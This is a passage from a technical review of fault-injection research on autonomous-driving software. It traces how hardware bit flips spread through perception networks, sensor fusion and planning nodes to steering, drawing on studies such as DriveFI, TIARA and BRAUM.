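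Here fₙ is the share of the program's instructions that are of type n, and rₙₘ is the rate at which the beam causes error pattern m in that type. The term pₙₘ, which comes from fault injection, is the probability that this pattern silently corrupts the output. The factor s accounts for how quickly the GPU issues the program's instructions.

Hari and colleagues found that either half of the method, used alone, overestimated the rate of silent corruption and gave different trends.

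The DiverseAV paper cites earlier research in which estimates from fault injection were comparable to results from beam tests. This supports using injection to estimate how often a program's output is wrong, but the comparison does not cover the later steps, in which a simulator turns wrong commands into motion.

### AVFI and Kayotee

Before 2018, most studies of faults in self-driving cars tested single components, such as a perception network. *AVFI*, a 2018 workshop paper by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, proposed testing the whole driving loop. Its driving agent was a single neural network that steered a car through the CARLA simulator using one front camera.

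AVFI could inject four classes of fault: damaged sensor data, corrupted values in hardware or in the control commands, delayed or dropped messages, and noise in the neural network's weights. It measured the share of trips the car completed in time, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from injection to the first violation.

AVFI provided a method for studying bit flips in a closed loop, but its published results cover only delays and camera faults, such as noise or water drops on the lens. A delay of 30 frames (two seconds) between the network's output and the actuators greatly increased the number of violations per kilometre.

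Violations per kilometre are a sensible measure for faults that last the whole drive, such as a dirty lens, but for a single bit flip the figure also depends on how far the car drives after the flip. DriveFI and DiverseAV instead counted the runs in which something went wrong.

*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) injected faults into NVIDIA's own driving stack, DriveAV, rather than a simple agent. It could flip bits in the GPU and CPU as well as corrupt the outputs of software modules, so the researchers could follow an error from the processor through the software to the car's motion. They recorded a safety violation when the car needed more distance to stop than it had before a collision, or when its distance from the lane centre changed by more than 0.5 metres. NVIDIA's restrictions kept them from publishing any numbers in this paper, but figures for DriveAV appeared in the DriveFI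 paper.

The two papers define silent data corruption (SDC) differently. Kayotee counted a change in any monitored variable, such as the class of a detected object, while DriveFI counted only corrupted actuation commands. The same runs would therefore give a higher SDC rate under Kayotee's definition.

### Variation between golden runs

Two fault-free runs of the same scenario are rarely identical. Small differences in timing change which sensor reading the software uses, and the control loop carries the effect into later steps. In the DiverseAV tests, the car's path varied by up to 50 centimetres without any fault. A deviation counts as an effect of an injected fault only if it exceeds this natural spread.

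For DiverseAV, Jha and colleagues averaged the car's path over the golden runs and recorded a trajectory violation if the car was ever at least 2 metres from that average. This threshold is well above the natural variation, but it misses smaller effects, such as a 1-metre sideways drift that may already have taken the car out of its lane.

Kayotee compared each monitored value with its range in the golden (fault-free) runs and also tested for outliers. One of DriveFI's measures counted the runs in which the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the lane centre, than in any golden run. With 50 golden runs, another fault-free run has a 1 in 51 chance of going beyond each of these two extremes. Up to about 4% of runs would therefore be counted even if the injected faults had no effect, so small differences in this measure are weak evidence that the faults mattered.

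Gan and colleagues repeated their fault-free run 5,000 times, which reduces the chance of a new record value in the next run to 0.02%. They counted an output as corrupted if it lay outside the fault-free range by more than three times the mean value. Taken literally, this rule gives almost no margin to a steering angle that averages close to zero, but a speed that averages 10 metres a second could be 30 metres a second outside its fault-free range without counting as corrupted.

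### How much a few thousand runs can show

None of the 2,400 GPU injections in DriveFI caused a hazard, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.125%, or one hazard in 800 injections. This limit comes from the rule of three. If each injection causes a hazard with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 runs without a hazard, or 104 days on one machine at five minutes per run.

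Only about 46 of the 2,400 injections silently changed an actuation command, so there is much less evidence about corrupted commands. None of these cases produced a hazard, but as many as 6% of such commands could still be hazardous.

In the DiverseAV tests, 6 of 1,500 transient GPU faults (0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15% to 0.87%) led to an accident or a trajectory violation. The interval accounts only for randomness in which instructions were corrupted, not for roads and traffic outside the tested scenarios or hardware errors that a bit flip models poorly.

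The DiverseAV interval lies entirely above the DriveFI limit of 0.125%, but DiverseAV used a different driving agent and deliberately dangerous scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in just ahead of the car. Four of its six events were deviations of 2 metres or more without a collision. The two accidents alone give a rate of 0.13%, with an interval of about 0.02% to 0.48%, which overlaps DriveFI's range of 0% to 0.125%.

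## How errors spread through perception networks to the steering angle

Neural networks do much of the arithmetic in a modern driving stack, so a processor fault often corrupts a value in one of them. Whether the error reaches the steering depends largely on how far the corrupted value is from the correct one, where it is in the network, and whether it is a weight or an activation.

### From one wrong number to a whole feature map

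A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across its input. At every position it multiplies the kernel's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from one kernel form a feature map, a kind of image that shows where a certain pattern appears. The next layer takes these maps as its input.

A wrong activation first affects only nearby values. If the next layer has 3 × 3 kernels, the error can spread to a 3 × 3 patch in each of that layer's maps. After a second such layer it can cover 5 × 5 values, and after ten layers 21 × 21. Many networks also shrink their maps, so a patch of the same size covers more of the image.

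An error in a weight spreads faster because the layer applies the same kernel at every position. It can change every value in one feature map, and the next layer normally uses that map to compute all of its own feature maps.

The chip's design also affects how far an error spreads. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, distinguished errors in the arithmetic circuits from errors in buffers, the small memories that hold values for reuse. The chip reads a value in an arithmetic circuit only once but may read a buffered value many times, and each reading carries the error into another calculation. They estimated that some of the buffers in Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, could raise the chip's failure rate more than a hundredfold.

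A particle strike can also corrupt many values from the start. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites neutron-beam experiments in which faults corrupted whole rows, columns or blocks of a feature map and turned some values into infinity or NaN.

### How a network shrinks or enlarges an error

Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) recall in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* that researchers used to believe neural networks largely absorbed soft errors. In 2017 they tested this belief on four image classifiers in a simulated accelerator, injecting 3,000 random faults for each latch. They counted a fault as silent data corruption (SDC) when it changed the network's top-ranked class, in one case from truck to bird. The classifiers are now dated, but current networks still use many of the operations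 that shrank or enlarged the errors.

ReLU, an activation function that replaces every negative value with zero, can mask errors. If an error changes −3 to −300, ReLU outputs zero either way. Max-pooling can also mask errors because it keeps the largest value in each small block of a feature map and discards the rest, along with any errors in them. Li and colleagues found that ReLU and pooling masked 84% of faults on average before the last layer of AlexNet, one of the four classifiers they tested. Only about 5.5% of the errors that reached the last layer changed the ranking of the classes.

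ReLU passes a large positive error on unchanged, and max pooling selects it because it is the largest value in its block. Correct activations tend to lie near zero, so the most harmful bit flips turn a high exponent bit from 0 to 1 and make a small number huge. Of the wrong values that changed AlexNet's classification, 80% lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with fewer than 10% of those that didn't. Limits on activations, a common protection, rely on this difference.

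Newer networks often use GELU instead of ReLU. According to Zheng and colleagues, GELU also gives outputs close to zero for negative inputs, so flips in a negative input's fraction bits have little effect.

Normalization rescales each value according to the values around it. A huge wrong value increases the number by which the layer divides, so normalization shrinks the error. In AlexNet, which normalizes after its first two layers, errors in those layers changed the answer less often than errors in later ones. But a huge wrong value also causes normalization to shrink the correct values around it, which can do harm. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied a game-playing agent whose planner is a large language model. It traced the planner's weak tolerance of frequent errors to the model's unusually large activations combined with the normalization that follows them.

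The number format limits how large an error can become. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats. One had 21 bits for the whole-number part and could represent values up to about 2 million, while the other had five and could represent values only up to about 32. Faults changed AlexNet's classification 7.19% of the time with the wider range and 0.03% with the narrower one, even though both formats expose the same number of bits to faults.

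An error that survives all this still has to change the network's final decision. A classifier reports the class with the highest score, so a small change in the scores matters only if the top two classes are nearly tied. An object detector discards any box whose confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an error that lowers an object's confidence from 0.90 to 0.85 doesn't remove the object, but one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

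Errors near the end of a network have fewer chances to disappear. Li and colleagues found higher SDC rates in the last layers of three classifiers. In these layers, every value feeds into every value of the next layer, and the results directly determine how the classes are ranked.

### Missed, phantom and shifted objects

An image classifier outputs one label per image, but a driving stack also needs object locations. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, flipped random single bits in three object detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, using street scenes from the KITTI and Lyft datasets and everyday photographs from CoCo. They counted an image as silently corrupted if the flip changed the number of false detections or missed objects without producing NaN or infinity. This happened for 0.4% to 1.8% of flips in activations and 1.5% to 4.2% of flips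 in weights.

The damage in a corrupted image was often severe. The table gives averages over the corrupted images only.

| Detector and dataset | Phantom objects added by an activation flip | Real detections lost to an activation flip | Phantom objects added by a weight flip | Real detections lost to a weight flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 | 41.3% | 59 | 21.7% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 | 46.6% | 145 | 21.3% |
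| RetinaNet, CoCo | 33 | 16.1% | 7 | 4.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 | 33.3% | 0 | 29.6% |

Phantom objects may make a car brake unnecessarily. A confidence threshold would not have removed the phantom objects in YOLOv3, because faults raised the average confidence of its detections from about 0.5 on KITTI to 0.99 or more. After a bit flip in a weight, phantom boxes covered an average of 81% of the KITTI image, which would leave a planner hardly any free road.

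Missed objects are a different danger, since the car may not brake when it should. Faster R-CNN added no phantoms on average but lost about a third of its correct KITTI detections. Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, barely reflected this loss, changing by less than 0.1% under activation flips even though 0.7% of images lost more than 30% of their correct detections. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, average precision made the problem look worse than it was, falling from 89.4% to 34.4% under weight flips because a few images contained so many confident phantoms.

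Shifted objects are harder to count. Qutub and colleagues accepted a box as correct if its class matched and the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the two boxes' combined area. They counted a box that shifted further as both a phantom and a missed object. Bit flips that only moved a box or only changed its class were rare.

However, this criterion does not count smaller shifts as errors. A box that moves sideways by a third of its width, or 60 centimetres for a vehicle 1.8 metres wide, still has an overlap of exactly 0.5. The detector results are therefore a poor measure of position errors of a few tens of centimetres, which can matter a great deal for steering.

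An error that lasts for one frame may also be less serious than these images suggest, because a tracker can ignore an object that appears only once. To study lasting errors, Qutub and colleagues held single bits of YOLOv3 at 1 throughout a 126-frame video. They counted a phantom object as persistent if it appeared in about 10 of the 15 frames in half a second of video. After adjusting for bits they had not tested, they estimated that 1.8% of such faults in activations and 3% in weights would create persistent phantoms. A transient fault in a stored weight can have the same effect if it flips the bit to 1 and nothing rewrites the weight.

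### Transformers and bird's-eye-view networks

Many newer detectors are transformers. Their attention layers calculate each value as a weighted mix of values from across the image, so a single layer can spread an error to the whole image. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single bit flip in an attention layer could make the DINO-DETR detector report objects that weren't there.

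Transformers tolerated bit flips better than convolutional networks in a comparison covering about 3.3 million runs of four detectors. The attention layers of DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR generally did better than the convolution layers of YOLOv3 and SSD, whether one bit flipped or ten. This may be because attention turns its mixing weights into shares between 0 and 1, so an error there cannot multiply a value by a huge factor.

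The layer-by-layer comparison covered only the attention blocks of the transformer detectors, so it left out, for example, ResNet-50, the conventional convolutional network at the start of DINO-DETR. Syed and colleagues also counted only flips in the sign and exponent bits, which produced faulty detections in up to about 6% of runs. If flips in the 23 fraction bits do no harm, the rate for random flips would be up to about 1.7%, which is within the range Qutub and colleagues found for older detectors.

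Bird's-eye-view networks merge data from several cameras, and often from lidar, into one overhead map of the surroundings. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) describes how corrupted features from one sensor can contaminate this map and cause detection to fail. A hardware error could spread through the map in the same way. But a failed sensor damages much more of the input than a flipped bit does, and usually for longer, so these results cannot show how often a bit flip would affect detection.

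### Nearly eight million flipped weights

Detector studies like these follow errors only as far as the network's output. Hegde and colleagues used a two-step method, TIARA, to follow errors from a network's weights to the motion of a simulated car. They tested YoloP, which detects objects, marks the drivable area and finds lane lines. The three tasks share the network's early layers, and each has its own final layers, called a head.

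For steering, only the lane lines matter. The software transforms the part of the image that contains them into a view from above. It then collects the pixels of the left and right lines, fits a curve to each and calculates the lane centre. The controller steers according to

δ = −arctan(e / l) × k

where δ is the steering wheel angle, e is the sideways distance to the lane centre at a point l metres ahead, and k converts the angle of the road wheels into that of the steering wheel. The formula uses only the current lane estimate. Once the estimate is correct again, so is the command, although the car may have drifted in the meantime.

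The tests covered nine driving scenarios on a three-lane highway. The road was straight, winding, or straight with another vehicle cutting across the lane markings, and each version was run in daylight, at night and in rain.

The first step, the static analysis, used still images. Hegde and colleagues flipped the most significant bit of each of YoloP's 7,940,846 weights, one at a time, ran the network on three representative frames for each combination, and measured how far the estimated lane centre moved. The nine combinations took more than 71 million tests in total.

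No combination of flips in layers 15 to 33 changed the lane estimate. Hegde and colleagues explain that finding lane lines does not directly use some of these layers, which mainly serve to detect objects and the drivable area. The result therefore applies only to lane keeping. The same flips might make the object detector miss a pedestrian, so they cannot be assumed harmless in a car that also brakes for obstacles.

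Elsewhere in the network, the largest error depended on the road:

- 0.041 metres on the straight road
- 0.50 metres on the winding road
- 1.30 metres on the road with the other vehicle

A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. An error of 4 centimetres is negligible, but a car that followed an error of 1.30 metres would leave the lane. Hegde and colleagues attribute the severe effects on the obstacle road to the other vehicle, which hid too much of the lane markings for an accurate estimate.

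### From the lane estimate to the steering wheel

In the second step, Hegde and colleagues took the 1,000 most damaging faults from the static step for each of the nine combinations and ran a closed-loop simulation with each fault. Each simulated drive lasted 23 seconds, with the lane-centring function steering the car at 12 km/h.

The TIARA experiments introduced each bit flip before the drive began and removed it only afterwards, so the affected weight was wrong for all 460 camera frames. The same would happen if a bit flipped in memory and nothing reloaded the weight. The results do not apply to a calculation error that lasts one frame, which would have affected the steering for only a twentieth of a second. A car at 12 km/h moves 17 centimetres in that time.

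A wrong weight may also have little effect until the scene changes to one where that weight matters. In one high-impact run, a large lane error appeared only after 6.75 seconds. The steering angle then jumped to 45 times its fault-free value, and the lateral (sideways) acceleration to 114 times its fault-free value, before the controller corrected most of the deviation.

The table shows how many of the preselected faults raised the steering wheel angle or the lateral acceleration above 1.5 times the fault-free maximum. The last column gives the highest lateral acceleration in any run.

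| Weather | Road | Large steering angle | Large lateral acceleration | Highest lateral acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Straight | 0.5% | 1.2% | 5.72 |
| Daylight | Winding | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.36 |
| Daylight | Obstacle | 12.6% | 44.4% | 5.67 |
| Night | Straight | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.56 |
| Night | Winding | 0.8% | 3.1% | 13.94 |
| Night | Obstacle | 70.2% | 66.0% | 7.23 |
| Rain | Straight | 3.8% | 7.6% | 5.82 |
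| Rain | Winding | 2.3% | 39.7% | 8.02 |
| Rain | Obstacle | 35.1% | 44.8% | 6.85 |

The percentages make the obstacle road look somewhat worse than it was. The fault-free car hardly had to steer there at night, so any angle above about 4 degrees counted as large. Under the same rule, the threshold on the winding road at night was about 95 degrees. The low threshold explains only part of the difference, though, because about 60% of the night runs with the obstacle exceeded 1.5 radians (86 degrees).

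The largest steering wheel angle was 9.42 radians, or one and a half turns, in eight of the nine combinations. This was probably the limit of the simulated steering.

The highest lateral accelerations in the table are hard to interpret. At 12 km/h, a steady turn with a radius of 5 metres, about the tightest an ordinary car can make, produces only 2.2 m/s², so the higher values must come from sudden jolts or from a quirk of the vehicle model.

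Few of these disturbances took the car out of its lane. Hegde and colleagues counted two lane departures in daylight, three at night and nine in rain, where water drops on the camera made the faulty lane estimate worse. Most of the severe effects in the moving car came from flips in the head layers. The controller and the closed loop largely masked flips in the earlier layers, even though those layers had been more sensitive in the static step on the winding and obstacle roads.

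### What the 0.2% to 0.9% refers to

Hegde and colleagues report that about 0.2% to 0.9% of faults caused critical failures. These figures match two and nine lane departures per 1,000 runs, so their denominator is the 1,000 preselected faults in a combination, not the nearly eight million flips of the static step. That denominator may be too small, because they give one total of departures for each weather condition, which comprised 3,000 runs on three roads. If the totals cover all three roads, the range is 0.07% to 0.3%.

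The figures don't measure how often random faults cause failures, because they cover only the flips that moved the lane estimate most, about one in 8,000 for each combination. Every flip also hit the most significant bit, and most flips in lower bits would do less damage.

In a separate check, Hegde and colleagues drove the car in daylight with 200 faults that had barely moved the lane estimate and 200 that had not moved it at all. Both sets produced steering close to normal, which supports the selection. However, a sample of 200 without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, and even a much lower rate would mean many harmful faults among eight million.

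They also ran 1,692 flips in weights chosen at random from all layers. On the winding road in daylight, they list critical steering effects for 55% of these flips, but in the main results for the same road, only 0.5% of the faults chosen for their harmfulness had a large effect on steering. The two percentages probably measure different things, so the random sample does not provide a usable rate for random faults either.

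Closed-loop runs for every weight would have taken about 264,000 hours, or 30 years, on one machine. Selecting faults in advance cut this to about 6,650 hours of single-core computing for the two steps together.

### Emergency lane keeping and the hardware check

Hegde and colleagues also tested emergency lane keeping, which intervenes only when the car gets within half a metre of the lane boundary. The simulated car travelled at 60 km/h and drifted towards the boundary at 0.3 metres a second. Two high-impact faults led to lane departures, and none of the low-impact faults did. In the high-impact run they describe, the wrong lane estimate kept the controller from steering the car back. An emergency function offers little protection against errors in the perception network it relies on.

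For the hardware-in-the-loop check, YoloP ran on an NVIDIA Jetson board, and the lane-centring controller ran on a separate real-time machine. The simulator sent camera images over a network, and both computers ran at 10 cycles a second. Hegde and colleagues repeated ten faults from the daylight tests, five with high impact and five with low.

The high-impact faults caused two lane departures in simulation and two on the hardware, while the low-impact faults caused none in either. Average steering activity was up to 19% higher on the hardware. This check suggests that the simulation's timing did not distort the main result, but it covers only ten faults, and the injected bit flips were no more realistic than those in the simulation.

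### When one network drives

An end-to-end network has no separate object list, so an error can reach the steering angle without passing a confidence threshold, a tracker or sensor fusion. For the same reason, an error cannot delete an object by pushing its score just below a threshold. A small internal error normally causes only a small steering error, which the car can correct in the next cycle.

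In the TIARA tests, the controller and the closed loop kept the car in its lane under more than 99% of the preselected faults. If the network outputs the steering angle itself, there is no controller, so the car's inertia and the next camera frames have to absorb whatever error remains.

The few available measurements suggest that driving networks mask most errors internally. In results that Li and colleagues compiled from several studies in 2025, an error in one activation affected the output with a probability of 0.12% for DAVE, NVIDIA's early steering network, and 0.092% for a network from the driver-assistance company Comma.ai. For image classifiers, the probabilities ranged from 0.1% to 1.62%. These figures show that a single network can mask nearly all random errors without help from later modules. They do not prove that driving networks are more robust than image classifiers, because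 the studies used different number formats and kinds of error, and a change in steering angle is not the same as a change of class.

The most recent evidence comes from robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) flipped 300 random bits in the 8-bit weights of OpenVLA, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The model then completed 80% of its simulated tasks, compared with 88% without flips. This difference could be chance, because only 50 trials were run without flips. A real robot arm running another model succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with emulated random flips and in 14 of 20 without them.

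Three hundred flips in 7 billion weights corrupt about one weight in 23 million, while a single flip in YoloP corrupts one in 8 million, so the large model had proportionally fewer wrong weights. But a particle strike usually flips only one or a few bits, whatever the size of the model, so 300 flips are far more than a strike would usually cause. If the flips are chosen deliberately, a handful can make such a model fail completely.

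The number format made a large difference here too. When Gao and colleagues stored the weights in bf16 (a 16-bit floating-point format with eight exponent bits) instead of as 8-bit integers, ten or more random bit flips produced NaNs. A NaN would stop the robot from working, but software can detect it easily.

Xie and colleagues tested much higher error rates, and put the errors in calculations rather than stored weights. Their Minecraft agent uses a language model to plan the task and a smaller network to choose each movement. Both networks tolerated up to about one wrong bit in 10 million. At higher rates, up to one in a thousand, the movement network was much more robust than the planner.

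These robot and game results measure whether the task eventually succeeds, which is a lenient test for driving because a car that leaves its lane beside a lorry may crash before it can recover. The Minecraft agent has 12,000 steps to finish a task and gets a new plan if it spends 600 steps on one part without success.

Lasting errors also make it harder for the closed loop to recover. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) reports tests in which a robot's joint locked for a while and then worked normally again. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the robot completed its task afterwards, because it had moved too far from the positions its model normally operated in. A wrong weight in a driving network could cause a similar problem if the car drifts to an unusual position before the software reloads the weight.

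Evidence from whole end-to-end driving systems is still scarce. According to *Argus* (2025), no earlier work had focused on improving their system-level resilience. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) describes closed-loop tests with bit flips in the network weights of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it searches for dangerous flips and does not measure the effect of random ones. To find out whether a single network is more fragile than a modular stack, researchers would need to inject the same random faults into both on the same roads.

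## Where sensor fusion, filters and program logic stop errors

In a modular stack, an error in a neural network's output must pass through several other programs before it reaches the steering. These programs compare sensors, discard data, choose between branches and smooth signals, and any of these steps can mask the error. The most detailed measurements come from the 14,196 fault injections that Gan and colleagues made for BRAUM in 2022, while Autoware drove a simulated car in CARLA.

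### How BRAUM traced an error

Autoware uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which each algorithm runs as a separate process, called a node, and sends its results to other nodes as messages. The nodes form a graph that leads from the sensors to the actuation commands. Gan and colleagues injected errors into 23 nodes, nearly all the nodes involved in driving.

The experiments used three kinds of error. Flipping random register bits in a running node imitated transient faults, adding a random error to a node's output imitated software bugs, and replacing outputs with false but possible ones imitated attacks. These replacements included changing an object's class, deleting its bounding box, inserting a 240 × 240 pixel box where there was no object, and moving the car's estimated position by 5 to 300 metres.

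After each run, the researchers checked the actuation commands. If the commands were normal, some node had masked the error, so they traced back node by node from the last one until they reached the injection point. The masking node was the one with a corrupted input and a normal output. They then repeated the injection with extra code that recorded how that node used each input, which led them to the statement that had stopped the error.

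BRAUM counts an output as corrupted only if it falls outside a margin of three times the mean value, so "masked" errors also include those that reached the output but stayed within the margin.

The error propagation rate (EPR) is the share of errors injected at one point that corrupt the actuation commands. It differed enormously between nodes.

| Stage | Node | EPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor preprocessing | Both lidar point filters | 0% |
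| Perception | All seven nodes, from detection to the cost map | 0% |
| Localization | Wheel odometry (can_odometry) | 0% |
| Localization | Velocity relay | 2.4% |
| Localization | Position relay | 8.7% |
| Localization | Lidar localization (ndt_matching) | 23.4% |
| Planning and control | astar_avoid, lane_stop, lane_select | 0% |
| Planning and control | waypoint_planner | 0.68% |
| Planning and control | Path following (pure_pursuit) | 17.8% |
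| Planning and control | lane_rule | 26.9% |
| Planning and control | Velocity setting (velocity_set) | 36.3% |
| Planning and control | Command filter (twist_filter) | 69.2% |
| Planning and control | Command gate (twist_gate) | 80.6% |
| Planning and control | Decision maker | 100% |

If Gan and colleagues spread the injections evenly, each node received about 617, and a node with a measured rate of 0% could still have a true rate of up to about 0.5%. The rates also combine all three kinds of error. Random register flips often hit values that a program no longer needs, so rates of 81% and 100% suggest that the count includes only errors that changed the node's output.

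*VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used only bit flips in CPUs and GPUs. It measured rates of 20.3% for path following, 70.8% for the command filter and 80.2% for the command gate. These are close to the earlier rates, so the earlier study's mixture of errors probably did not distort its results much.

A node with a high EPR may not be the main source of corrupted commands, because a particle is less likely to strike during a short calculation. In measurements by Wan and colleagues, the command gate ran for less than 0.1 milliseconds per cycle, lidar localization for 35.2 milliseconds and camera detection for 42.2 milliseconds. If faults strike in proportion to running time, lidar localization, with an EPR of 23.4%, would corrupt about 100 times as many commands as the gate. Camera detection would corrupt none if its EPR is really zero, but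 it runs for so long that even an EPR of 1% would make it corrupt more commands than the gate.

### Spare lidar points and second sensors

Autoware first removes the lidar points that belong to the road surface, so any error in those points is removed too. Gan and colleagues tested a harder case by moving up to 80 of the points that remained after filtering. One filter output roughly 1,700 to 4,000 points and the other 900 to 1,350, so 80 points were about 2 to 9 percent of the output. No error reached the commands, because the many correct points still outlined the objects. The test did not cover faults that wipe out a large block of points.

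Autoware can next mask an error when it combines the camera's bounding boxes with the lidar's. The fusion node pairs boxes that agree in label, position and area. It keeps the camera box from each pair and any unpaired lidar box, and it drops unpaired camera boxes. If a bit flip moves a camera box to the wrong place, the match fails and the node uses the lidar box instead.

A second fusion produces the cost map, a grid that tells the planner which areas to avoid. An area counts as occupied if a bounding box covers it or if lidar points lie in it. This is a union: either source is enough. Applied to single errors, the two rules have these effects:

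| Error | After camera and lidar fusion | In the cost map |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses a vehicle | Lidar box remains | Vehicle present |
| Camera reports a phantom | Box dropped for lack of a match | Phantom gone |
| Lidar detector misses a vehicle | Camera box dropped for lack of a match | Lidar points still mark the vehicle |
| Lidar detector reports a phantom | Unmatched lidar box remains | Phantom present |
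| Fault deletes a vehicle after fusion | Vehicle missing | Lidar points still mark the vehicle |
| Fault adds a vehicle after fusion | Phantom present | Phantom present |

The union restores missing obstacles but cannot remove false ones. For a restored obstacle, the lidar points give the planner only the occupied area, not the obstacle's speed or whether it is a cyclist.

### Inputs that the program does not read

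A corrupted value is harmless if the program takes a branch that doesn't use it. The velocity_set node, which adjusts the car's speed for obstacles and stop lines, works roughly like this:

```
if condition_1 or condition_2:
    obstacle_point = f(position, velocity, lidar_points)
    stopline_point = g(position, velocity, lidar_points)
else if condition_3:
    final_point = h(safe_path)
```

The first two conditions depend on the detection range and on crosswalks. Neither was met in the runs Gan and colleagues describe, so the node never read the position or velocity, and errors in those values went no further. The third was met in some runs, which let through errors in the safe path from astar_avoid. It is unclear how many errors got through, because the paper also lists an EPR of 0% for astar_avoid.

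This kind of masking depends on the road. A test drive without crosswalks may never run the code that reads the car's position, so an error in that position may have no effect there but could matter at a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting.

State machines also stop some errors. Autoware uses three, for the mission, the car's motion and its behaviour, and each responds only to the signals that matter in its current state. For instance, a corrupted "go" or "stop" signal has no effect while the car waits for someone to engage the autonomous mode. But an error in the decision maker's output puts the car in the wrong state, and every such error in the tests reached the actuation commands.

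### Errors that shrink on the way

Some nodes weaken an error without removing it. Autoware updates the car's position by adding the distance travelled since the last update, which is the velocity multiplied by a short time step. If the velocity is wrong by 10 metres a second and the step lasts 0.01 seconds, the position is off by only 10 centimetres. Each update starts from the previous position, so the offset remains until Autoware corrects it by comparing the lidar points with the map.

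Gan and colleagues describe this mechanism in lidar localization, but the 17.8% they attribute to it is the EPR for path following. The EPR for lidar localization is 23.4%, so it is uncertain how much of either figure is due to the small time step.

The command filter is a low-pass filter, which damps sudden changes. In one run it reduced an error from 62.1% of the correct value to 35.4%. It let through 59.7% of errors in the group of up to 10%, 67.0% in the group of up to 20%, and all of the larger ones. If these figures are exact, at least three quarters of the injected errors must have been in the first two groups, since only 69.2% of all errors got through. A set of errors with more flips in high exponent bits would get through more often.

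### Rating a whole path

To predict what happens to an error, Gan and colleagues give each node a fault tolerance level. They rank three kinds of behaviour:

no masking < attenuation < full masking

A node with branches counts as either no masking or full masking, depending on which branch the program takes in the current frame.

An error can usually reach the actuators by several paths. It has to pass every node on a path, so the strongest node determines that path's rating. Because the error needs only one path to get through, the weakest path determines the overall rating.

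Their example has five nodes. N0 sends its output along two paths, N1 → N2 → N4 and N3 → N4, and N4 produces the commands. With m₁ to m₄ for the behaviour of the later nodes, the level of N0 is

F(N0) = min( max(m₁, m₂, m₄), max(m₃, m₄) )

Let 0 stand for no masking, 1 for attenuation and 2 for full masking. Suppose N2 masks errors fully, N3 attenuates them, and N1 and N4 do not mask them. The first path has the value max(0, 2, 0) = 2 and the second max(1, 0) = 1. The smaller value is 1, so errors from N0 are attenuated but still reach the commands.

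Suppose that N2 masks errors only because it usually skips the branch that reads them. When the car approaches a crosswalk and N2 takes that branch, its value drops to 0. The first path's value is then max(0, 0, 0) = 0, and so is N0's. N0's errors now reach the commands at full strength, even though N0 itself has not changed. The software therefore has to recalculate the levels for each frame, working backwards through the graph from the actuators in a single pass.

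The three levels are coarse. Path following and the command filter are both rated as attenuation, although their EPRs are 17.8% and 69.2%. Two weak filters in a row get the same rating as one, even if together they remove most of an error.

A more serious problem is that the formula can overestimate masking when the paths meet in a fusion node. If N4 masks errors by comparing the two paths, it gets the value 2, and the formula predicts full masking for N0. But an error in N0 can corrupt both paths in the same way, in which case N4's two inputs match and the comparison doesn't detect the error.

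In Autoware, the filtered lidar points go to the lidar detector and also directly to the cost map. If a fault deleted all the points on a vehicle, the detector would miss the vehicle and the cost map would show free space in its place. The camera might still detect the vehicle correctly, but the fusion node would drop the camera's box because no lidar detection matched it.

### Are perception errors always masked?

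Gan and colleagues attribute the 0% for perception to the two fusions, but their data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Errors injected into the finished cost map did not reach the commands either, even though both fusions had already taken place and could not repair them. The paper classifies the cost map node as having no masking of its own, so its masking level depends on later branches. Those branches apparently stopped the errors in these runs, and they would have stopped many errors from earlier perception nodes even without fusion. The 0% therefore partly reflects the roads and situations in the test.

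The 2019 DriveFI tests also seem to support full masking. Jha and colleagues report that 0.02% of GPU injections led to a misclassified object and that none of these misclassifications changed an actuation command, which they credit to sensor fusion. But 0.02% of 2,400 injections is less than one, so the percentage must refer to something else, perhaps frames or objects. The number of misclassifications behind the result is unknown and may be very small.

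Sensor fusion can correct only the errors that occur before it. In tests on Apollo 3.0, a search for single corrupted values that would make the car unsafe produced 561 candidates. About 15% of them changed an obstacle's class after fusion, and none changed the class reported by the camera alone. *Toward resilient autonomous driving* (Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp, 2023) describes every module in Apollo as a single point of failure, because the next module has no other source for the same information.

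Detecting obstacles in a way that does not depend on the object list can help stop errors. NVIDIA's DriveAV has an extra network that looks for drivable space, so it can detect a blocked road even if the object detector has lost the obstacle. Apollo 3.0 had no such network. When Jha and colleagues overwrote module outputs in Apollo, corrupted lane classes pushed the car beyond the extremes seen in fault-free runs in 43% of simulations, and corrupted obstacle classes did so in 10%. DriveAV was not vulnerable to lost lanes or obstacles in this way. However, DriveAV drove on motorways and Apollo in towns, so the extra network may not explain the whole difference.

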